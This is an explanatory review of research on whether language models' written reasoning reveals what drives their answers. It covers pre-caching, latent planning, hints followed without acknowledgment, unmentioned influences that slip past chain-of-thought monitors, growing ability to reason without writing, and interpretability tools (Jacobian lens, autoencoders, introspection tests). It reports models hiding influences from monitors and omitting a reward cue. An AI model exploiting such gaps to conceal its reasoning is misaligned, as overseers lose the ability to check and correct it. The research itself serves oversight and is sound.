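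The researchers first built a task that requires a model to compute values before it needs them. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the model must output $x$. If it is on, the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. Ten sines are too much to compute at once, so the model does best if it computes and stores one at each position. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant about nine in ten of the stored sines were never needed. Their error was then 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

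The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so without pre-caching, the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction. They trained another model to make only that prediction while reading the ordinary model's states. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the current token by about 0.02 nats. In a model of this size, most of what early states contribute to later predictions therefore seems to be breadcrumbs.

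The advantage of ordinary training grew with model size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger ones. These results are harder to interpret than those for GPT-2 because the Pythia models had already received ordinary training before the comparison began. All the texts were also only 64 tokens long, so the test can't measure preparation over a long chain of thought.

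Filler tokens are a good place to look for pre-caching because predicting the next dot in a row takes almost no computation. Wu and colleagues found evidence of pre-caching in multiplication, and they suggest that a myopic model might be unable to use filler tokens at all.

### Rhymes and other plans

The best-known evidence of planning in a large model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line. When they changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

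Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, derive a definition of planning from this experiment. An internal representation counts as a plan if it causes the model to write both a particular later word and a context that fits that word. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may have a representation of "Austin" that causes it to write "Austin" two words later. But that representation doesn't cause the model to write "is", which would come next whatever the capital was. So it isn't a plan under this definition, even if "Austin" can be decoded early and its representation causes the output.

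Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of planning uses the word before a noun. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Small Qwen3 models always wrote "a", while Qwen3-14B got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features, components of the internal states that each respond to roughly one concept. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger helped on cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models favour anyway.

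Rhyming couplets require a plan for the whole line. The larger Qwen3 models found a rhyme more than half the time but rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. They tracked the sound they needed and when the line was about to end, which is enough to choose a rhyme at the last moment.

Other studies found signs of earlier preparation. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the last word of the first line influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in all the models tested. But that last word sets the rhyme, so the steering may have changed the sound to be matched rather than a rhyming word already chosen. Steering at the line break avoids this problem, but it worked in only some models, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the coming rhyme is easier to decode at the line break than at the first word of the new line, and that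 this difference grows with model size.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several tasks and measured how much the internal states before the first output token reveal about the states at later tokens. This information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens when the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high when they had to find a path through a network. For short paths, the early states revealed more about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as they would if the model worked backwards from the goal.

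Each network had two correct paths and a dead end. When the model solved a short path correctly, its early states contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not take as about the dead end. On longer paths the ratio was 1.45. A probe on such states might well find a correct answer that the model never writes.

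## Can something shape the answer through necessary reasoning and still go unwritten?

If a model settles on its answer before it writes anything, its reasoning text may only justify that choice. Some of the best-known failures of written reasoning fit this description. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) recounts two of them. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues planted in a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations, and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often leave out hints they have used. A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, so it does not have to mention the hint.

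In July 2025, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that such failures have a limit. If a task takes more serial computation than one forward pass provides, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text, so a reader should be able to find a trace of whatever the model has to work out.

### Hints that take arithmetic to follow

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this on Gemini models with the GPQA science questions, according to Dhoot and colleagues. In one version, a tag next to the question gave a wrong answer. In another, the model had to compute the wrong answer from a rule. One such rule in the replication is the remainder of X + D after division by 4, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to option C.

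When given simple hints, the Gemini models chose the hinted wrong option much more often than they did with no hint, and they often didn't mention the hint. When given complex hints, they chose the hinted option about as often as with no hint, and when they did follow a hint, they often wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using only questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint. Simple hints raised the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it by 3 to 38 percentage points over the baseline, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the rate was close to the baseline for most models and only five points above it for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

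These results are consistent with the argument but don't establish it. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't work out the answer without writing the steps, or because it is less likely to use a planted answer after working it out in writing. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also measured how much the models needed written reasoning to decode five kinds of hint. On hints that involved multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. These hints are easier than they look, because only the remainder after division by 4 matters, and it can be found from the last two digits of each number. So whether a hint requires written reasoning can depend on the model.

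Even when models could decode a hint without writing out the calculation, they usually wrote it out. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it was 30% or lower for every model and kind of hint. Much of the visible calculation therefore seems to come from habit, which training can change. The developers of OLMo-3 have published versions of the model from several stages of training. After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the model followed a simple hint without acknowledging it in 43% of the answers that followed the hint, corrected for chance. The figure was 57% after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

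### A remark that takes several steps to understand

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) studies influences that look more like ordinary context. Its prompts present an everyday choice, such as which flight to book, and include a passing remark that counts against the option the model usually picks, such as that an airline's parent company has broken wage laws. A monitor based on GPT-5 is told which remark to look for, then reads the reasoning and decides whether the remark played a part in the choice.

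When the prompt stated the fact directly, the monitor detected its influence in 12% of the cases in which the model had changed its choice. Duzan and Cooper Stickland then split the fact into a chain of links scattered through the prompt. In a simplified example, one company operates the airline, that company hires another for ground handling, and the second company has paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were long enough that a model could connect the airline to the fine only with written reasoning. This took six links for most models and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

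With the chains, detection rose to 51% overall. It rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5 but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. The monitor still missed about half of the changed choices, a much weaker result than Emmons, Jenner and colleagues obtained with arithmetic. However, the preliminary check shows only that a model needs reasoning to connect the airline to the fine, not that every changed choice depended on that connection. For the Claude models, the monitor also had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some of the links.

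### Four levels of necessity

A model may need written reasoning for one part of a task while something else affects the answer by another route. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels. Each level concerns a particular factor that a reader wants to know about, and each adds a condition to the one before. In the paper's running example, a model diagnoses a patient, and the factor is the patient's age.

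- **Level 0:** The model may not need written reasoning at all, because the diagnosis is easy.
- **Level 1:** The model can't reach the diagnosis without written reasoning, but it may not need the reasoning to take account of age. For instance, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units first, and could then allow for age in a single forward pass.
- **Level 2:** Age can't have its effect separately from the reasoning. It might slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
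- **Level 3.*m*:** The model needs at least *m* forward passes in a row that deal mainly with age.

The older hint experiments belong to Level 0. Bürger and colleagues think the complex hints of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues very probably reached Level 3, since decoding one takes several steps that deal only with the hint. If so, the good results with those hints are weak evidence about Levels 1 and 2, where the model needs its reasoning but may never have to write a sentence about the factor.

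### A minimum for how often a factor mattered

To find out whether reasoning text leaves out an influence, an experimenter first needs to know how often the influence occurred. Bürger and colleagues estimate a minimum by removing one sentence from the prompt. Write $p_1$ for the share of responses that are correct when the prompt includes the sentence, and $p_0$ for the share when it doesn't. The minimum share of correct responses that the sentence influenced is

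$$R = \frac{\max(0,\;p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 500 of 1,000 responses when the prompt states the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. If the model can still reach at most 400 correct diagnoses by other means when it knows the sex, then at least 100 of the 500 correct responses depended on it, and $R$ is 20%. If only 15 of the 500 texts use the patient's sex in their reasoning, the share is 3%. The monitorability score is the second share divided by the first, with a maximum of 1:

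$$M = \min\!\left(1,\;\frac{0.03}{0.20}\right) = 0.15$$

The true influence may be greater than $R$. If a model is always right when it sees a certain laboratory value and right half the time without it, $R$ is 50%, even if the model relies on the value every time. A score below 1 therefore means that the text mentions the factor less often than $R$, the minimum rate at which the factor influences the answer.

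The method can't identify which responses the factor influenced. Each response involves thousands of random draws, and any change to the prompt can alter the text that follows, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about proportions across many responses. They counted only cases in which the sentence raised the share of correct responses by more than eight points, and reported a factor only if this happened for more than five patients with the same diagnosis.

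Level 1 also required that the model's probability of giving the correct answer be below 1% when it had to answer without reasoning. This rules out cases where the model had already settled on the answer and merely justified it in writing.

### The patient's sex and a question about thyroxine

Bürger and colleagues' clearest results come from real thyroid patients' records from the 1980s. Each prompt lists up to 22 facts about a patient, including age, sex, medication and hormone levels, and the model must choose among ten diagnoses. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, with up to 2,000 responses for each version of a prompt.

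For each correct answer, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classified each fact as not mentioned in the reasoning, mentioned, or used in an inference. Only use in an inference counted as acknowledging an influence, because Qwen3-8B often begins by repeating the patient's details and then never returns to most of them. On a sample of thyroid responses, the classifications matched the researchers' 95% of the time.

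The two facts that stood out were the patient's sex, which influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a sentence about whether there was a query about thyroxine (a thyroid hormone given as medication), which influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either one, so both scores were close to zero. These figures include only patients whose diagnosis the model couldn't reach without reasoning. On a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses, Qwen3-8B also used the patient's age and sex much more often than its written reasoning showed.

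One patient in the paper is a 61-year-old man with a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a total thyroxine level of 114. In one response to the full record, Qwen3-8B mentions his sex only in the opening summary. It classifies 114 as normal and correctly diagnoses compensated hypothyroidism, in which TSH is high but thyroxine is not low. In a response to the record without his sex, it describes 114 as "a bit low" and diagnoses primary hypothyroidism.

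In a third response, to a record that left out his age but kept his sex, the model also called the thyroxine level of 114 a bit low and made the same mistake. These responses therefore don't show that his sex changed how the model read the level. Individual responses can suggest how an influence might work, but only the shares across many responses show that it exists.

The comparison also measures the effect of including a sentence, which may differ from the effect of the fact it states. For most patients like this one, the sentence about thyroxine states only that there is no query about its use. Repeating the word "thyroxine" might shift the diagnosis whatever the sentence states about the patient. Requiring more than five patients rules out quirks of a single prompt but not a general effect of the wording. Replacing the sentence with another of similar length and vocabulary would help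 separate the effect of the wording from that of the fact. Wording is a less natural explanation for the effect of sex, which is stated in a single word.

### Holding the reasoning and its cached states fixed

These results establish a failure at Level 1, but the model might have written its reasoning about the hormones and then taken the patient's sex into account in one last step. Bürger and colleagues tested this with a form of cache transplant on patients with compensated hypothyroidism, using 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query.

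They started with reasoning the model had written without the fact in its prompt. They cut this reasoning off at 20 evenly spaced points, made the model answer immediately at each one, and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. Before that point, the model may not have reasoned enough to reach the diagnosis. Long after it, the text may already state the answer, leaving little room for new influence.

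At that point the researchers built a mixed cache, taking the prompt's cached states from a run that included the fact and the reasoning's cached states from the run without it. The model then processed only the last token before the answer, so the fact could affect the result only during that one forward pass. Because the two prompts differed in length, the researchers shifted the position numbers to keep every reasoning token in its original place.

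The measured quantity is the direct effect, the change in the probability of the correct answer when only the prompt's states change:

$$\text{direct effect} = P(\text{correct}\mid \text{fact in prompt, reasoning frozen}) - P(\text{correct}\mid \text{no fact})$$

If the model normally applied the fact in one last step, the direct effect should be about as large as the full effect of including the sentence. It was only about 7% as large for sex and 14% as large for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore had to pass through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2.

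The method may underestimate the direct effect somewhat. With 20 test points, up to a twentieth of the reasoning can pass between the moment the model settles on an answer and the next test point, and a conclusion may appear in the text in that gap. This seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, but a finer search would show how much it matters.

### Through the words or through the cached states?

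Freezing the reasoning fixes both its tokens and the vectors cached at their positions. In a second version of the experiment, Bürger and colleagues fixed only the tokens. The model read the same tokens after a prompt that included the fact, and computed new vectors for them. The fact could then affect the vectors at every position in the reasoning without changing the text.

| What stays as it was without the fact | Effect of sex that remains | Effect of the thyroxine query that remains |
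|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens and their cached states | about 7% | about 14% |
| Reasoning tokens only | about 8% | about 22% |

For both sex and the thyroxine query, most of the effect disappeared once the words were fixed. This suggests that these facts change the answer mainly by changing what the model writes. Letting the cached states change made almost no difference for sex, but it raised the remaining effect of the thyroxine query by about eight points, so some of that influence probably passes through states that the text doesn't show.

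An influence can therefore affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. When the model writes that a thyroxine level is normal, later steps may use that judgement, and a reader who takes it at face value would not be wrong. But the model would have written the judgement less often if the prompt had left out the patient's sex, and the reader can't see this from the text. The influence shows only in how often the model writes one sentence rather than another, and no single sentence is false or coded.

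The percentages don't neatly separate the influence carried by words from the influence carried by states, because a fact might need both. For example, it might lead the model to write a comparison and also change how later positions read that comparison. Holding the words fixed would then remove the whole effect. The experiment also covers only a few patients, one diagnosis and one model.

Nor does it explain why the model chose different words. Every choice of word begins in the internal states. Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

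- The fact slightly biases many steps towards one answer, without the model reasoning about it as such.
- The model uses the fact implicitly. Normal ranges for laboratory values can differ between men and women, for example, and the model might apply the right range without saying why.
- The model reasons about the fact explicitly in its internal states but doesn't write that reasoning down.

All three could change the words, so the freezing experiments can't distinguish them, and Bürger and colleagues leave the question open. The difference matters to readers. A doctor who applies the normal range for men without mentioning it has left out something routine, but leaving out deliberation about the patient's sex would be more serious.

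Bürger and colleagues add that the same three explanations might account for failures in easy tasks, where researchers usually assume that the model justifies an answer it has already chosen. They found slight evidence of this in two smaller models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B. On some questions, these models gave the hinted answer only when they reasoned first, so they couldn't have settled on it beforehand, yet they still didn't always acknowledge the hint.

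### Why sustained reasoning may still be visible

Bürger and colleagues expect the written reasoning to become informative at Level 3.*m* once *m* is large enough. A model that needs many consecutive steps to think about one factor has to write something during those steps, and it usually writes about what it is working on. A slight bias, by contrast, can spread over hundreds of steps about hormone levels. Bürger and colleagues make exceptions for models trained directly against a monitor, models with strong control over what they write, and reasoning that people can't read.

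The definition concerns what the forward passes compute, not which tokens they produce, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be visible in the text. A model can work on a problem while writing dots, but dots add no serial depth, so a long serial calculation still has to pass through tokens that carry its intermediate results. The hypothesis is that those tokens will be ordinary, readable words. The results for arithmetic hints support this, but those for chains of companies, where the detection rate was 51%, support it only partly.

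Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless tasks, as stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. Because the experiments needed so many responses (about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors), the largest model had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The score also depends on a judgement about what a text ought to mention. The judgement is that a factor with a sizeable effect was among the main reasons for an answer, but such a factor may only have tipped a series of close decisions. Since the method can't show that a factor had no influence, a model that described every fact as important would get a perfect score.

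### How well reasoning text predicts behaviour

Measures of monitorability differ in what they require of the text. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the term broadly, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Monitoring monitorability* (2026), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, defines it more narrowly, as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. The property may be that something in the prompt influenced the answer, that the model took a certain step, or that the result has a certain feature, such as code that passes its tests without solving the problem.

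Guan and colleagues' main score multiplies how often the monitor flags cases that have the property by how often it leaves the other cases unflagged. A monitor that is right about 90% of the cases with the property and 80% of those without it scores 0.72. Without the second rate, a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Duzan and Cooper Stickland report that leading reasoning models score roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall on Guan and colleagues' tests.

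On their own tests of passing remarks and other unannounced influences, the same measure gave very different results:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 0.16 |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 0.49 |
| Hard questions after examples whose answers share a position | 0.18 |
| Choice of software library for a coding task | 0.81 |

The hard questions came from a set on which written reasoning greatly improves accuracy. In the worked examples before each question, the correct answer was always in the same position, and this changed 10% to 34% of the models' answers. The monitor caught 75% of these changes in Grok 3 Mini and an average of 5% in the other models. Picking an option by its position takes no reasoning, so this failure may belong to Level 0 even though the questions themselves needed reasoning.

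A text can also give a complete argument and still omit an influence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. But the correct thyroid response could score well on coverage, since a reader can reach the diagnosis from a high TSH and a normal thyroxine level without knowing the patient's sex. Coverage measures whether the written argument is sufficient, while the score of Bürger and colleagues measures whether the text names what influenced the answer.

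Hint experiments on newer models show smaller gaps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open-weight reasoning models failed to acknowledge a misleading hint, in either the reasoning or the final reply, in 11.8% of the answers it influenced. These hints were planted in the prompt, which makes them easier to name than a slight shift in how a model reads a laboratory value.

Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved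 problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the computation in Astra is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, so extra layers alone probably can't explain such an increase. Newer models seem to do more with the depth they have. A task at Level 1 for one model may therefore be at Level 0 for its successor, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed chains of 15 links where six were enough for the other models. Developers can't assume that a task which forced one model to show its working will force the next one to. Newer models may still write out as much of their working as older ones, since Dhoot and colleagues found that models often write out calculations they could do silently.

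## Can researchers, or the model itself, read the internal states?

Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so anyone who wants to follow it may have to look at the vectors. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the vectors at rows of dots. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that go further. The Jacobian lens turns a vector into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few sentences. The model may also be able to read its own states, since its later layers have access to those cached at earlier positions.

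### A lens built from average effects

The Jacobian lens measures how a change in a middle layer affects the final vectors. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and a large second number in the last layer made the model write "spider". Researchers raise the first number at layer 15 by 0.1, and the second number in the last layer rises by 0.2. Raising the first number at layer 15 therefore pushes the model towards "spider". The logit lens would miss this because it treats the first number at layer 15 as if it were the first number in the last layer. The ratio of the two changes, here 2, is a derivative, and the Jacobian is the matrix of all such derivatives.

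The Anthropic team averages this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$ in them, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(x_t^{l})=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_l\,x_t^{l})\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

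The average matters because a derivative from a single prompt would also reflect how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In a question about legs, a "spider" vector raises the probability of "8". Over many different texts, its most consistent effect should be to make the word "spider" more likely later. The top of the list therefore contains words the model is disposed to write if the context calls for them, including words it never writes. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, and in the team's tests it tended to show the answer rather than the unwritten steps.

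### Swapping an unwritten step

The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer, so researchers can exchange one concept for another. To swap "spider" and "ant", they measure how much of a residual-stream vector lies along each token's direction, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". The lens found "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, the model wrote "6". Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer for the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

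The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", in which case the swap could insert the new answer directly. To check, the team also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last position of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. Patching confirmed that the computation depended on these values at those depths. The model had carried out three dependent steps in one forward pass without writing the intermediate results.

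The team also tested rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens detected "fight" in the model's internal state at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the team replaced "fight" with "light" in that state, the line ended in "morning light". This changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so the representation counts as a plan under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, as does the one for "rabbit" in the 2025 poem experiment.

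Unwritten steps can also be unrelated to the text the model is producing. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation.

Writing steps down seems to make a model less dependent on these representations. The team removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The team's explanation is that a model no longer has to hold a result internally once it has written it down.

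### What the lens misses

A broader swap test was less successful. The team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of prompt, such as ones that ask for a country's capital, main language or continent. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or may represent them along different directions from the number words. In either case, a model may be using a concept that the lens doesn't list.

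Such gaps arise partly because the lens outputs only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how its concepts are related, so it might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating which belongs to which. The team also couldn't tell whether the noisy early layers hold nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

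Lens directions also account for at most a tenth of the variation in the residual stream. Much of the rest appears to serve routine processing that never requires the model to name anything. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character count appeared in the lens. Changing the lens directions for the count did not affect the line breaks. When the team asked how long a line was, the count did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. The team warns that training could also make harmful behaviour routine, and it might then not show up in the lens.

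An independent test on GPT-2 failed to reproduce the method's advantage over the logit lens. The logit lens predicted the model's own next token better in all 11 layers tested of the smallest GPT-2, and in 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. But next-token prediction is a poor measure of this method. The method is meant to list "spider" where the model is about to write "8", and a next-token test counts that as an error. In Anthropic's own tests, the method's next-token accuracy was near zero in the early layers.

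The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens's formula averages over later positions. The test used models with at most 355 million parameters and at most 150 passages to compute the average, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. The test didn't cover unwritten intermediate steps, so it doesn't show whether the swaps would work in a model of that size.

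### Turning a vector into sentences

A natural language autoencoder can describe things that have no single-word name. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a residual-stream vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

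$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - R(z)\rVert^{2}\right], \qquad z\sim V(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector, $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is the description $V$ produces, and $R$ is the reconstructor. No one has to know what the vector represents, because the vector itself is the target.

The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus read passages of text and listed what a model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The researchers then updated the reconstructor by ordinary training and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to a closer reconstruction.

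They measure success on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The first stage typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Checking whether a description is true

A description could score well without meaning what it appears to mean, because the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, as in the Catalan program that adds 10 to everything it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

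Descriptions can still contain false statements. Researchers can check some of these because they know what text the model was reading. For instance, after a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source the passage never mentions. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Statements about a passage's theme were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more reliable. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

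Statements about the model's own reasoning can't be checked against any text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of the method by outside researchers, does not classify even implausible descriptions as false. If a description mentions dogs when the model is reading a recipe, the model's computation probably doesn't involve dogs, but no one can rule that out.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. At the end of a line about a man who grabs a carrot, the verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state included "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's residual stream at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The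 method worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might promote that word regardless of what the model had planned. In a test that avoids this problem, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting vector at one position in the system prompt, made odd answers much more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something the choice depended on. However, the behaviour appeared only under certain sampling settings.

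A second method, tracing which components of the internal states influenced a reply, can confirm a description. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer is 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a person reading the conversation would see the mismatch but no explanation for it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and later relied on that result. Tracing showed that a component for numbers ending in 91 had been active while the model read the problem and that it outweighed the tool's result.

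Even with these checks, the verbalizer may add its own inferences to what the vector contains, because it is a language model. It also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens to describe one position in one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### What a model can do with its earlier states

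As janus argued, the architecture lets a model read its earlier states, and cache transplants show that models use them. But using a state is different from reporting on it. A model was trained on many human descriptions of thinking, and could write a plausible report without consulting its earlier states.

Lindsey, whose experiments first appeared in October 2025, therefore sets conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate and must change if the internal state changes, and the model must not be able to infer the state from its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state in some way before describing it. For example, a vector that only pushes the model to write "love" could make it complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, without the model having recognized anything. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet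 this last condition.

In the basic experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it noticed one. To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's residual stream just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When Lindsey added the resulting vector at the best layer and strength while the model responded, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. The Claude models in general use never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

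Opus 4.1 often reported the injection before it had written anything related to the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. It still failed about four times in five under the best conditions, and it may have invented any other details it gave about the experience. Models never encounter injected vectors in training, so the test doesn't measure how well they could report a step they had computed themselves, such as the 21 in the sum above.

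The concepts that models can report seem to overlap with those the Jacobian lens can read. The lens team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport or an animal, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part along lens directions, which contained only 6% to 7% of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. The first swap had some built-in advantage because the lens's directions come from effects on words, but most of what the model represents about a concept apparently contributes little to its reports.

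### Words placed in the model's mouth

Lindsey's most relevant experiment involves asking a model about words already in the conversation. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and used software to insert an unrelated reply, such as "bread", as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to write that or had done so by accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

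Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" at positions before the inserted reply, without changing the text. Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting a random one. Injecting the matching concept later, at the question about whether the reply was an accident, had no similar effect.

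The tokens are the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the states, as in a cache transplant. If the model judged an inserted word only by rereading the words and working out again what it would have written, the injection would make no difference. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its cached next-token predictions, which, for its own reply, record what it was about to write.

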